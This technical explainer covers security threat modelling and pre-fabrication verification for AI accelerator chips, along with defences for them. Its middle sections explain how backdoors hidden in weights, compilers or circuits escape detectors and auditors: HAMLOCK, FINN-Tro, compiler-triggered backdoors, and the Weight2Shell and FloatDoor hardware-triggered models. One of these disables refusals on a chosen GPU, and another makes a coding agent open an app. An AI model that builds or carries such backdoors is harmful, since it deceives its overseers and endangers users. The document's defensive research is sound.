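"No job can read an address outside its region, whatever commands it sends" is a better assumption than "Customers are isolated from each other" because it specifies what to test, and a single counterexample would disprove it.

The team keeps its assumptions in a register. Each entry gives the assumption, its owner, the test that could disprove it, the threats that depend on it and the next review date. Some tests check the operator's procedures rather than circuits. For example, if the team assumes that the operator would find any device attached to a server within a day, the operator can send someone to attach a harmless dummy and measure how long it takes to be found.

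Assumptions carried over from ordinary computing can be false. Penso thinks the first to fail with language models is that the same input always gives the same output. Answers vary with settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and with details of how the model is run. A monitor that compared repeated answers word for word would report tampering where there was none. A usable assumption might be that the numerical results of two runs differ by no more than a stated amount when the random settings are fixed.

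The team can also record its assumptions about parts it can't inspect. If a supplier won't reveal a memory controller's design, the team can list which assets a malicious controller could read or change, and what the team is relying on to rule that out.

Assumptions also expire. A team might once have written that Rowhammer does not work on GPU memory, which researchers have since disproved.

### Ranking the threats

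A rough ranking of the threats is enough at this stage. It should reflect how bad the harm would be, what the attack costs, how many chips or customers one successful attack would affect, and whether firmware could fix the flaw after tape-out. Threats that require a change to the circuits need to be addressed before tape-out.

Andreas Kuehlmann of the chip-security firm Cycuity suggested on the panel that defenders think about an attack's business plan. The panel also heard a US Department of Defense rule of thumb that the defender has won if breaking one chip costs an attacker $1 million, but has lost if the same sum breaks a million chips. This rule works when each chip holds a different secret, but works badly for model weights, because every server running A's model holds the same weights and a thief needs only one copy.

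The table below lists eight threats to the example chip, with the most urgent first.

| Asset | Attacker | Route | Harm | Assumption to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | Insider at the chipmaker | Signs altered firmware | Control of every chip that loads it | No single employee can produce a valid signature |
| A's weights | Co-tenant B | A job requests an address in A's region | B copies the model | No job can change the region limits, and the firmware always sets them correctly |
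| Key that decrypts A's weights | Host administrator with brief physical access | A device on the host's memory helps a rogue virtual machine pass attestation | A sends the key to the attacker | Nobody can attach a device without the operator finding it within a day |
| A's activations | Co-tenant B | Reads what A's last job left in working memory | Exposure of users' data | Working memory contains only zeros when a job starts |
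| Correctness of A's weights | Co-tenant B | Rowhammer | Plausible but wrong answers | No pattern of memory accesses causes a flip that error correction misses |
| Separation of A and B | Supplier of the memory controller | A hidden circuit skips the address check after a rare trigger | An accomplice reads A's data | No input makes the controller skip the check |
| Availability of the chip | Co-tenant B | Loads a model that causes a deadlock | A's service stops | The chip recovers from any stalled job within one second |
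| Design of A's model | Remote user | Measures response times | A competitor learns the architecture | Response times do not reveal which of two candidate architectures is running |

The order is debatable. A deadlock is probably more likely than most of the threats above it, since Meta's chip deadlocked without any attacker, but the harm ends when the chip restarts, and firmware may be able to prevent a recurrence. The hidden circuit could do as much damage as the theft of the weights, but it requires much more from the attacker. It would also be hard to respond to if the chip detected it in use because, as Leef pointed out, shutting the chip down may be what the adversary intended.

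### Whether to leave physical attackers out

The third row is the most disputed, because many vendors would leave it out. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are confidential computing features of processors that encrypt a customer's virtual machine in memory and are meant to keep out even the host's administrator. Both vendors exclude physical tampering with the memory from their threat models.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues tested that exclusion in *DDRop*. They built a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and a memory module and drops selected writes. The old encrypted data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor treats it as current. TDX and SEV-SNP do not guarantee freshness, meaning they do not prove that encrypted data is also current.

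The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first device to interfere actively with DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier devices only monitored DDR5 and had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed. The attacker must control the host's software and have physical access to the machine once, for a few minutes, to install the DDRop board. The rest of the attack happens in software. The parts cost $159 per board in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development.

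On Intel servers in TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues read a victim's memory and then restored what they had altered, so the victim's attestation did not change. They also made their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. TDX's stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, blocks tampering with other customers' machines but does not prevent this forgery.

Both vendors had set out their position on such attacks almost a year earlier. Intel (2025) repeated in October its 2021 statement that its memory encryption does not protect against replayed data when the attacker has physical access. The security firm Fortanix had already warned Intel of a possible attack using a device that replays memory. Intel considered the attack out of scope and did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through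 DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), also called physical attacks out of scope and planned no mitigations.

AMD has been more flexible in practice. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack as outside the company's threat model but lists updates against it from December 2025. Presumably that flaw was easier to fix in firmware than the lack of freshness protection. AMD also excludes some attacks that aren't physical. Its response to *TDXRay*, a study of how host software can trace a protected machine's memory accesses, puts known side channels of this kind out of scope.

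The vendors have a reasonable case. They left out freshness so that encryption could cover the large memories of cloud servers, and they documented this limit. Locks, cameras and staff checks may well protect a data centre more cheaply than extra circuits in every processor.

Customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider, but the provider's technicians can reach the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access that a government compels, which a provider's guards might not stop. In its 2026 security report, Intel advertises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads", which a customer could easily take to cover attacks by a technician using a circuit board.

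Forged attestation may be worse for AI companies than an attacker reading memory directly. Before A releases the key to its weights, it checks that the virtual machine asking for the key is genuine. If an attacker's machine passes that check, A sends the key to the attacker, and the accelerator's own defences are never used. Protected GPUs can have the same problem because they rely on a protected virtual machine on the host. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* covers TEE.fail, an October 2025 attack that extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD systems, including attestation keys from the Intel systems. The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia GPUs.

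Hardening the processor would not close this gap, because DDRop leaves the processor's silicon untouched. AMD is building this kind of protection into the back of its silicon, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026).

A chipmaker can therefore leave out defences against physical attacks if it records the exclusion as an assumption and makes the data-centre operator responsible for it. This is adequate for A if A fears B or an outside hacker. If A fears the operator, the party responsible for the assumption is also the suspected attacker, so A should keep its most valuable weights on servers in a building it controls or trusts. Intel suggests that platform owners use certificates to show which machines are theirs. A could then check who is responsible for a server, but not whether someone has opened it.

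The exclusion also needs a review date. An earlier device worked only with the older DDR4 memory, but when SecurityWeek reported on it, the inventors already expected that a more advanced one could attack DDR5. A team that had excluded physical attacks because its servers used DDR5 would have had to reconsider within a year.

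## Attacks divided between the model and the chip

Each threat in the table above has its cause in one place, such as an address that B's job requests or a circuit that a supplier hid, so one team can look for it there. Other attacks are split between the model and the chip, and a team that reviews only one half may find nothing wrong with it.

Most of these attacks are backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a small coloured square in a picture, and then gives an answer the attacker chose. Many scanning tools look inside the model for a path from the trigger to the wrong answer, while chip testers check that the hardware calculates and moves data correctly. Both checks can miss the backdoor if part of the path lies in the circuits, or if the trigger is the type of chip the model runs on.

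### HAMLOCK

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor for image classifiers that is split between the model and the chip. The attacker is a design house or factory that can add circuits to a custom chip. It can also read and change the model's weights, because the customer hands over the model to have it fitted to the chip. About 100 ordinary images are enough to tune those changes.

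The attack has three parts:

1. The attacker alters one to three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when a patch of 3 by 3 pixels appears in an image. The model still classifies the image correctly.
2. A detecting circuit watches those neurons. In the simplest version it reads a single bit. In the three-neuron version it checks the size of each value and reacts only if all three are high.
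3. An altering circuit then raises the score of the attacker's chosen class until that class wins.

This split keeps the circuits small because the neural network does the harder task of recognising the patch. An ordinary backdoor would not be enough. When Amgain and colleagues made one by training on poisoned images, they found no single neuron that cleanly separated images with the patch from those without it.

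The table gives the results on four image datasets. Attack success is the share of patched images that end up in the attacker's class.

| Dataset | Attack success, model alone | Attack success, with the altered chip | Largest loss of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | at most 0.2% | 96.8–100% | 1.0 point |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | at most 0.6% | 93.6–100% | 1.8 points |
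| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.1% | 93.0–100% | 2.8 points |

The one-neuron versions succeeded every time, and the lower success rates come from the three-neuron version. The accuracy losses are calculated from the paper's detailed results. The paper's text gives slightly smaller losses for three of the datasets.

The added circuits increased the chip's area by at most 0.10%. They increased power use by 3.39% in one very small accelerator, which used only 0.70 milliwatts, and by at most 0.05% in the other two. Amgain and colleagues did not make a chip, so these figures are estimates from design software for an older 45-nanometre process.

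Two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, detected none of the models altered for HAMLOCK, an attack split between the model and the chip. But they also missed DFBA, an earlier backdoor that lies entirely in the weights, so their failure doesn't show that splitting the attack hid it. Two other methods, IBD-PSC and TED, give better evidence that it did, because they caught 81 to 100% of the images carrying DFBA's trigger but did no better than chance on those carrying HAMLOCK's.

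Fine-tuning (a short period of further training) did not remove the attack either. The one-neuron versions still succeeded every time and the three-neuron version at least 89.5% of the time, even when the defender had examples of patched images. The model already labels those images correctly, so fine-tuning has no errors to correct. The attack also survived pruning, which deletes neurons that contribute little, but in this case Amgain and colleagues had adjusted the single neuron in advance so that pruning would not delete it.

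The evidence that the circuits themselves are hard to find is weaker. Amgain and colleagues argue that logic tests could never cover enough of a network's possible states and that normal manufacturing variation would mask the extra power the circuits draw. But they ran no hardware tests for Trojans, and physical inspection is a separate defence.

HAMLOCK is also less dangerous to the example chip than to its intended targets, specialised chips for small devices. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs and ordinary processors. On a chip that runs many customers' models, the attacker would also have to control the compiler (the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip) to send the altered neurons to the altered cores. The researchers expect this to be easy but did not test it. Giving the chip vendor only a stand-in model with random weights would make the attack much harder.

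### Compilers that change the result

An attacker who controls the compiler may not need access to the model. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes an attack on FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA. The attacker has no access to the user's model or training data, and could be a dishonest developer or someone who has broken into the compiler's supply chain.

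The altered compiler adds a counter to the circuit for the network's last layer. When the counter reaches a set number of inputs, the circuit changes the scores, either for one input in every cycle or for all inputs from then on. Ahmed and colleagues set that number to five. FINN's check never triggers the change, because it compares the circuit with the model on a single input and resets the circuit each time.

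They tested six variants on a real FPGA board. The most damaging one reduced the MNIST circuit's accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% and the CIFAR-10 circuit's from 84.19% to 10.00%, because it assigned almost every image to a single class out of ten. The mildest lowered accuracy by 0.90 percentage points. The variants used up to 7.49% more of some logic resources, but speed hardly changed and power stayed within 9 milliwatts of the original.

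Anyone who ran a few hundred images through the finished board would notice the worst variant if its counter were set to five, so a patient attacker would choose a higher number. At the CIFAR-10 circuit's speed of 1,995 images a second, a counter set to one billion would do nothing for almost six days of continuous use.

Even an honest compiler can activate a backdoor. To run a model faster, it merges and reorders calculations, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, define three standards for judging whether a compiled model C matches the original model M:

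- Semantic equivalence means that M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x.
- Decision equivalence means that M and C give their highest score to the same class for every possible input.
- Observable decision equivalence means that they do so for every input in a finite sample.

Chen and colleagues tested three widely used compilers on 100 random inputs per model. The scores differed by about a millionth or less and the chosen class never changed, so the compilers met the third standard but not the first.

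Chen and colleagues built models with a backdoor trigger that had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the uncompiled models, and the compiled and uncompiled versions agreed on all ordinary inputs. They also found triggers of this sort in 31 of 100 popular public models, which they had not altered. Agreement between the two versions on a random sample is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on inputs an attacker selects.

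### The same weights on different hardware

In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated an attack in which the attacker only has to supply a model's weights and doesn't need to tamper with the chip or the compiler. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes how the researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, a coding agent, using a modified model. Codex opened the Calculator app when the model ran on a Mac, but only returned the greeting when it ran on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint of a file's contents.

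The difference came from very small numbers. The model's weights use bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose smallest positive number at normal precision is 2⁻¹²⁶. The format can also represent smaller values, called subnormals, down to 2⁻¹³³, but not all hardware and software keeps them. CertiK doubled 4,096 values of plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰ on both machines. The A100 got every product right, while the Mac returned zero every time.

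CertiK trained the weights so that part of the network depends on whether such values survive. A neuron can then be active on the A100 and inactive on the Mac (The Hacker News, *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware*, 2026). Later layers use this difference to make the network behave differently on the two machines.

In another experiment, CertiK used the method to switch off a model's refusals. Antipov (2026) reports in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа* that the original model refused all 20 selected requests on both the Mac and the A100. The modified model still refused on the Mac, but none of its 20 answers on the A100 contained the usual refusal phrases. On 18 further requests, these phrases appeared in 17 answers on the Mac and none on the A100. The test only looked for refusal phrases, so it does not show how many answers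 were harmful. In the Calculator demonstration, Codex already had permission to run commands, and an agent with fewer permissions could do less damage.

Even if every chip handled subnormals the same way, chips would still produce different results, because they also add numbers in different orders and round at different points. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of 10,000 small terms that should equal exactly 1. An A100 returned about 0.99999994 and a newer H100 about 0.99999905.

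In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to amplify such differences until its output could depend on the platform it was running on. On a set of difficult coding tasks, the model wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of cases on the A100, the attacker's target, and in 15.7% on an H200, which stood in for the auditor's machine. Before they added the malicious behaviour, the rate was 11.8%. In a separate test of distinguishing an H100 from an H200, which belong to the same generation, a smaller model emitted the correct invisible marker for its platform 92% of the time.

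Loose and colleagues processed one request at a time. A busy server groups requests into batches, which also changes the rounding, so the attack might be less reliable there. Möller and colleagues tested batching against their own backdoors in image classifiers and found that it stopped some and left others almost unaffected.

Möller and colleagues also compared a whole A100 with one partitioned for sharing between users. For two of their three models, partitioning changed the results enough for a backdoor to work in one setting and not the other. If A tests its model on an example chip that it has to itself, the results may not hold once B shares the chip.

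### Errors that appear after years of use

Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, describe a different attack, which uses no trigger and leaves the model unchanged. The attacker, a factory or the supplier of a licensed block, swaps the input wires of some adders inside a chip's multipliers. The sums stay correct because a + b = b + a, but the swap puts certain transistors under stress for more of the time, so they wear out and slow down sooner.

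Chip designers leave a safety margin in the timing for normal ageing. Once the slowed transistors use up that margin, the multiplier starts returning wrong results. In simulations of a 22-nanometre process, tampering with the slowest path through an 8-bit multiplier added 29% to its delay after four years compared with normal ageing, and 48% in another multiplier design. When Heidary and Joardar tampered with more of the adders, average accuracy losses after four years were 51% for image networks, 26% for a network that classifies chemical compounds and 14% for a small language model.

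These figures assume that the designers' margin covers exactly four years of worst-case normal ageing, and a larger margin would delay the errors. The attacker can't choose which inputs go wrong, so this is sabotage rather than a backdoor. The attack still belongs in a joint threat model, because the same worn multipliers damage some models much more than others and an affected chip would pass every comparison with a good one while it was new.

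### Rows for the joint threat model

A joint threat model needs a row for each place where a model's behaviour depends on the chip. For the example chip, the team could add these four:

| Where the model depends on the chip | Attacker | What separate reviews would find | Assumption to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores process the values of particular neurons | Chip supplier who knows the weights | The model answers correctly and the chip's arithmetic tests pass | A core's result depends only on the current instruction and its inputs |
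| The compiler translates A's model | Someone who controls the compiler | The weights are unaltered and a short check passes | The answer to a request does not depend on how many requests came before |
| The chip rounds numbers in its own way | Supplier of A's weights | The file's digest matches and safety tests on other hardware pass | A's model behaves the same on this chip, shared or not, as where A tested it |
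| Multipliers must finish in time | Factory or block supplier | The logic is correct and new chips pass | Test results stay the same throughout the chip's service life |

As with each trust boundary, one person should be responsible for both sides of a row. The hardware designers should also tell model developers which number formats the chip uses, whether it keeps subnormals and whether the order of additions changes with load. Otherwise developers cannot tell whether the test hardware differs from the production chip.

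### Comparing outputs across hardware

The most direct test is to run the same weights and inputs on trusted hardware and on the production chip, then compare the results. The trusted hardware should come from a different maker and use a different compiler, or both systems might contain the same flaw.

As with repeated runs on one chip, the results need only agree within a stated tolerance. The team can set this tolerance from the differences it sees with a model it trusts. For a language model, it is better to give both systems the same text and compare the scores they assign to each possible next word than to compare their written answers, because one different word can change the rest of an answer.

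How well testing works depends on what share of inputs triggers the attack. If that share is p, the chance that n random tests include at least one such input is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A backdoor like FloatDoor's, which affects a large share of coding tasks on its target, should show up within a few dozen tests that check the code for flaws. It would take about three million tests to have a 95% chance of triggering a backdoor that affects one in a million inputs. HAMLOCK's patch might never appear in a test set.

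A could therefore also replay live requests on trusted hardware and compare the results. If A replays a random 1% of requests and an attacker uses the trigger 100 times, A has a 63% chance of replaying at least one of those uses. An attacker who needs the trigger only once would almost certainly avoid being replayed. The replays also put copies of users' data on a second system, which A would have to protect too.

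Investigators cannot tell from a mismatch alone which side is at fault. In CertiK's demonstration, the fault lay in the weights, and neither machine was compromised. A method used by Möller and colleagues could help. They ran the first few layers of a model on one GPU and the rest on another, moving the changeover point until the answer flipped. In one type of image model, most of the difference came from the first layer, while in two others it built up gradually.

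### Joint verification and the defences tested so far

Comparing outputs can only sample a model's behaviour. A proof of decision equivalence would cover every input, but Chen and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice because there are too many possible inputs. A team can instead check the steps between the model and the circuit:

1. The weights that A evaluated are the ones the compiler received, which a digest can confirm.
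2. The compiled program performs the model's operations, with rounding errors below a stated limit.
3. The circuit carries out each instruction correctly, whatever it processed before.

The last check should expose a counter like FINN-Tro's, and HAMLOCK's circuits if they are already in the RTL. It can't find circuits that a factory adds after tape-out, and it would miss Heidary and Joardar's swapped wires because the logic remains correct. The limit in the second check gives only partial protection, since Chen and colleagues' backdoors come from very small rounding differences.

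Amgain and colleagues propose design tools that compare the path a compiled model takes through the chip with the chip's layout, but they have not built one. The table shows how far their proposal and the other defences have been developed.

| Defence | Proposed or tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint checking of compiled model and chip layout | Amgain and colleagues | Not built |
| Verification checkers for compiler-generated circuits | Ahmed and colleagues | Left to future work |
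| Testing on the production hardware, and again after any change of hardware, driver or software | CertiK | Recommended; would have exposed the demonstrated behaviour if the tests included the right requests |
| Calculating in 32-bit precision | Loose and colleagues | Marker accuracy fell from 100% to below 1%, but the model ran more slowly |
| Pruning 10% of the weights | Loose and colleagues | Marker accuracy fell from 100% to below 1% |
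| One step of fine-tuning | Möller and colleagues | At most 6% of backdoors still worked |
| Mixed-precision calculation | Möller and colleagues | About 10 to 25% of backdoors still worked |

The successful defences were shown to work only against particular attacks. Loose and colleagues tested 32-bit precision and pruning only on the invisible marker, not on the vulnerable code, and they acknowledge that an attacker who expected these defences might get around them. Möller and colleagues built backdoors that worked in 32-bit precision from the start. Fine-tuning removed most of their backdoors but had little effect on HAMLOCK.

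A customer who downloads weights from a third party can still benefit from light fine-tuning, because it takes little compute and disturbs backdoors that depend on exact rounding. The safety tests should come after fine-tuning and quantisation, and should run on the production chip with the compiler and sharing arrangements that customers will use.

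## Checking the design's logic before fabrication

To check an assumption in the threat model before tape-out, an engineer turns it into a statement about particular signals in the RTL, chooses inputs that might violate it and decides in advance what would count as a failure. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* follows one threat through these steps on the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), whose RTL is public. An automated workflow built on language models produced the asset list, the threat model and the tests.

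### From a threat to a result: NVDLA's control bus

NVDLA consists of units that do a neural network's arithmetic or move its data. A processor sets up these units by writing to their registers over the configuration space bus (CSB). A module called the CSB master reads the address in each request and forwards the request to the right unit. Some units control direct memory access (DMA), so they can read and write memory without involving a processor. Someone who could reprogram those units might be able to expose a model's weights or activations, or send them elsewhere.

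The workflow listed five assets:

- the handshake signals with which the module accepts a request
- the data to be written
- the write control signals
- the logic that picks a unit from the address
- the interface to one of the memory units.

It then matched each asset to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness. Four of the five assets matched CWE-1220, "Insufficient Granularity of Access Control", so the threat model concentrated on that weakness.

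A request on this bus is a packet of 50 bits. One bit gives the type of transaction, one distinguishes a write from a read, 16 hold the address and 32 hold the data. That leaves no bits to identify the sender or its privilege level. The module also cannot refuse a request, because its ready signal is permanently set to 1. An untrusted sender could work out the address map and write to registers it should not control.

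The workflow planned five tests, which together made 31 requests:

| Test | Requests | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the main memory interface | 1 | Does the module forward it? |
| Write to three other units on the path to memory | 3 | Does it forward these too? |
| Read from the main memory interface | 1 | Does it accept reads as well? |
| Write to 17 mapped addresses and one unmapped address | 18 | Is any unit protected? |
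| Write to the main memory interface eight times in quick succession | 8 | Does the module ever make a sender wait? |

In simulation, monitors recorded 30 of the 31 requests arriving at the units, 29 of them writes and one a read. The module also accepted the remaining request, which was for the unmapped address, but sent it to an internal dummy target that the monitors did not cover. The module never made a sender wait.

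### Why this is a missing check and not yet an exploitable chip

The test software flagged all 30 forwarded requests as security violations. This result was almost inevitable, because the module's job is to forward requests and the test writes, though described as unprivileged, contain exactly the same bits as writes from trusted software. The simulation therefore confirms that this module has no check of its own. It doesn't show that an attacker can get a request to the module, and the study doesn't claim that one can.

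Whether the missing check matters depends on the rest of the chip. According to NVDLA's *Integrator's Manual*, the accelerator receives its commands from the host processor over the CSB. An introductory guide from NVDLA describes a "headed" design, in which a dedicated coprocessor manages the accelerator, and a "headless" one, in which driver software on the main processor does. In a headless chip, the main question is whether ordinary programs can reach the bus or only the driver can. In a headed chip, it is whether a customer can get the coprocessor to pass on a harmful command. If trusted hardware or software already stops anyone else from sending harmful commands over the bus, the missing check may do no harm.

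The engineer who builds NVDLA into a larger chip has to list everything that can send a request on the bus, including debug connections, and say what filters each route. On the example chip, the assumption might be "Only the control processor can place a request on the configuration bus". A hardware designer can check this against the RTL of the whole chip, and a firmware engineer can confirm that the control processor doesn't pass on customers' commands unchecked. The team should keep the finding open until both have answered.

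### Comparing the three repairs

The study suggests three repairs but does not report testing them.

**Filtering requests before they reach the module** requires no changes to NVDLA's RTL, which suits a company using a block it did not write. The filter only works if every route to the module passes through it. A later version of the chip could add a route that bypasses the filter, even if nobody changes NVDLA.

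**Adding the sender's identity or privilege to each request** would let the module apply different rules to different senders. However, the packet would grow, every sender would need changing, and the chip would have to stop senders from forging their identity.

**Holding the ready signal low until a request passes an authorisation check** is a larger change than it looks, because the present packet contains nothing to check. This repair needs the sender's identity too, either in the packet or on a separate wire. It could also block the firmware's legitimate requests if a refused request waits at the front of a shared queue. Accepting the refused request, discarding it and returning an error would be safer.

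For the example chip, the filter is probably enough, because only the firmware needs to write to the control registers. The extra identity bits would be worth adding if customers' jobs also had to set some registers.

### Writing a property for the example chip

The most serious threat from customer B was that B's job would request an address in A's region of memory. To turn a threat like this into a property, it helps to separate what needs protecting (the target), what someone might do to it (the action) and when that is allowed (the condition). *CHARGE* (Tan and Sturton, 2026) divides CWE entries in this way. Here the target is A's region, the action is reading, and the condition is that the request does not come from B.

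In words, the property is: whenever a request from B goes out to memory, its address lies inside B's region. In SystemVerilog, a common language for chip design and verification, an engineer could write:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  (req_valid && req_owner == CUSTOMER_B)
  |-> (req_addr >= b_first && req_addr <= b_last));
```

The first line applies the rule at every tick of the clock except during reset. The second limits it to valid requests that belong to B. The third gives the condition that must then hold. The arrow `|->` means "at the same tick", whereas `|=>` would mean "at the next tick".

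Experienced engineers get such details wrong. Tan and Sturton found three errors in a public collection of hand-written security properties. Two were uses of the same-tick arrow where the next-tick arrow was correct, and the third was a wrong address range.

Even a correct version of this property does not fully separate A from B. It leaves four things unchecked:

- **The owner label.** If B's job can label its requests as A's, the rule for B never applies to them.
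- **The limits.** Only the firmware should be able to change `b_first` and `b_last`, and B's region must not overlap A's.
- **The reply.** The chip could fetch A's data for A and then deliver it to B's core.
- **The size of a request.** If one request can fetch a long run of addresses, it could start inside B's region and end outside it.

The team can write further properties for most of these, but the firmware engineer still has to vouch for the values of the limits.

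### How a property can pass without testing anything

A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose an engineer debugging the chip's start-up told the formal tool to assume that only A's jobs run, then forgot to remove the assumption. Under that assumption, B never makes a request, so the property above would pass even if someone deleted the address check from the design.

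Engineers call a pass vacuous when a property holds trivially, without testing the behaviour it was meant to check. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists three causes: a triggering condition that never occurs, assumptions that rule out too much, and signal names that do not match the design. In older work on hardware verification at IBM, cited in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), Beer and colleagues found that typically 20% of properties passed trivially in the first formal runs. Commercial tools now check for vacuity as a standard step, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

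The usual safeguard is a second statement that asks the tool to find at least one run in which the condition occurs:

```systemverilog
cover property (@(posedge clk)
  req_valid && req_owner == CUSTOMER_B);
```

If the tool proves that no such run exists, the original pass was vacuous. But B's harmless requests alone can satisfy this check. A better one would monitor B's core, before the address check, and require a run in which B requests an address in A's region.

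A property that isn't vacuous can still be useless. When Tan and Sturton asked GPT-4.1 directly for security properties, none of the usable ones had an unreachable condition, but together they caught only one of 14 known flaws.

Deliberately breaking the design is a tougher test. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, had a language model write properties and then inserted 20 small faults per round into each design. If the properties caught fewer than 85% of the valid faults, the model received the missed faults and tried again. For six of the seven designs, the final properties caught 90 to 100% of faults.

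The exception was a memory controller, which scored 36.8%. Some of its faults changed timing in ways that had no visible effect within the clock cycles the proof covered, so the low score does not necessarily mean the properties were weak. On the example chip, the equivalent test is to delete the comparison with `b_last`, and if the property still passes, it is not protecting A.

### What each method can establish

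Engineers can check a property in several ways, and a pass means something different in each.

| Method | What it takes in | What a pass means | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | RTL, test inputs and expected results | Nothing failed in the runs tried | Speed, and the number of possible situations |
| Formal verification | RTL, properties and assumptions about inputs | The property holds for every input the assumptions allow, sometimes only for a set number of cycles | Large designs and faults that take many steps to reach |
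| Information flow tracking | RTL, secret data and places it must not reach | The tool found no forbidden flow, either in the runs tried or in any run, depending on the tool | The limits of the simulation or proof behind it, and false alarms from permitted flows |
| Fuzzing | RTL, starting inputs, a measure of progress and a way to recognise failure | Nothing failed in the inputs generated | Faults that need a precise series of steps |

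**Simulation** can look more thorough than it is. Teams often track coverage, such as the share of signals that their tests have switched on and off. In *VeriSegue*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran random tests on AxCore, an open-source accelerator. The tests reached 99.78% on this measure but found on average only 2.6 of ten known defects. Tests can switch every signal without producing the combination of values that triggers a defect.

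The expected results can also be wrong. On Gemmini, another open-source accelerator, He and colleagues found 53 cases in which the reference model reported a pass while the RTL correctly raised an error. AxCore comes with a simulator that reproduces the hardware's own overflow behaviour, so comparing the two would not expose that behaviour as a fault. Patching faults in AxCore's arithmetic recovered 47.8 points of accuracy in an image classifier and stopped language models from producing not-a-number (NaN) values. These were ordinary bugs, but the same gaps in checking could hide a security flaw.

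Formal verification considers every input at once, so it can find an attack that nobody thought to test. But many tools check only a limited number of cycles, so their guarantee often covers only those cycles. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used limits of 15 to 500 cycles. At the 1.35 GHz of Meta's MTIA 2i, 500 cycles last less than half a microsecond. A proof limited to 500 cycles could not rule out a malicious counter that waits for a billion inputs. A proof covering any number of cycles could, but it is harder to complete.

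Size is the other obstacle. In work by He and colleagues, the solver took about three seconds on simple targets in AxCore but failed on four deeper ones in a processor design of about 100,000 lines. The choice of solver also matters. Of the four that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried, one ran out of time on three designs that the others completed. Teams therefore tend to prove properties block by block and make assumptions about the neighbouring blocks. As with NVDLA, someone still has to check that the neighbours behave as assumed.

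**Information flow tracking** can catch leaks that the address property misses, such as A's data leaving through a debug register. Information has flowed from A to B if B sees any difference between two runs in which B does exactly the same things and only A's secret data differs. An ordinary assertion describes a single run, so it can't express this comparison directly, which is why Tan and Sturton leave information flow out of their system.

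In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used the method on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip into which competition organisers had inserted flaws. They found a path from encryption keys and input data to a register that software could read.

The method can also raise false alarms, as it did at Marvell. Engineers can mark some flows as permitted, such as the flow from a key to a message encrypted with it, but too many exceptions could hide a real leak.

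**Fuzzing** generates inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the design and alters them to reach more. It is slower to find faults that appear only after several correct steps. He et al. ran two other test generators on Gemmini for 200 minutes, and each found about one of seven known defects. Their own system found all seven in every trial, plus a new one. When the system's local search stalls, a language model reads the logic around the unexplored part and writes the steps needed to reach it. The local search, which takes little computation, then continues from there.

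Because the methods miss different kinds of bugs, Paria and colleagues combined them and added lint tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns such as mismatched signal widths. They treated each warning or failed test as a possible bug until they had traced it to the RTL and reproduced it independently. Some failures came from errors in the tests.

Even together, these methods cover only part of the threat model. Islam and colleagues write that pre-silicon techniques generally can't handle combined attacks, and that AI accelerators lack a standard platform for security verification. Power leakage needs separate methods, though design tools can estimate it before fabrication.

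### What AI tools can do

AI tools now help with every step from listing threats to repairing RTL. Their measured results vary widely, and some have hardly any.

*ThreatLens* (Saha, Al Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) automates threat modelling and test planning. For physical and supply-chain attacks, the system retrieves known threats from research papers and uses the engineer's answers about the design to drop those that do not apply. For attacks by software, it extracts security rules from the chip's documentation. It then takes the available equipment, time and budget as inputs and writes a test plan.

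For NEORV32, a small open-source processor, the system produced 854 rules. Saha and colleagues discuss two of them and show that real designs have broken both. They do not report how many of the rules were wrong or repeated, or which important ones were missing, so an engineer would have to review all 854.

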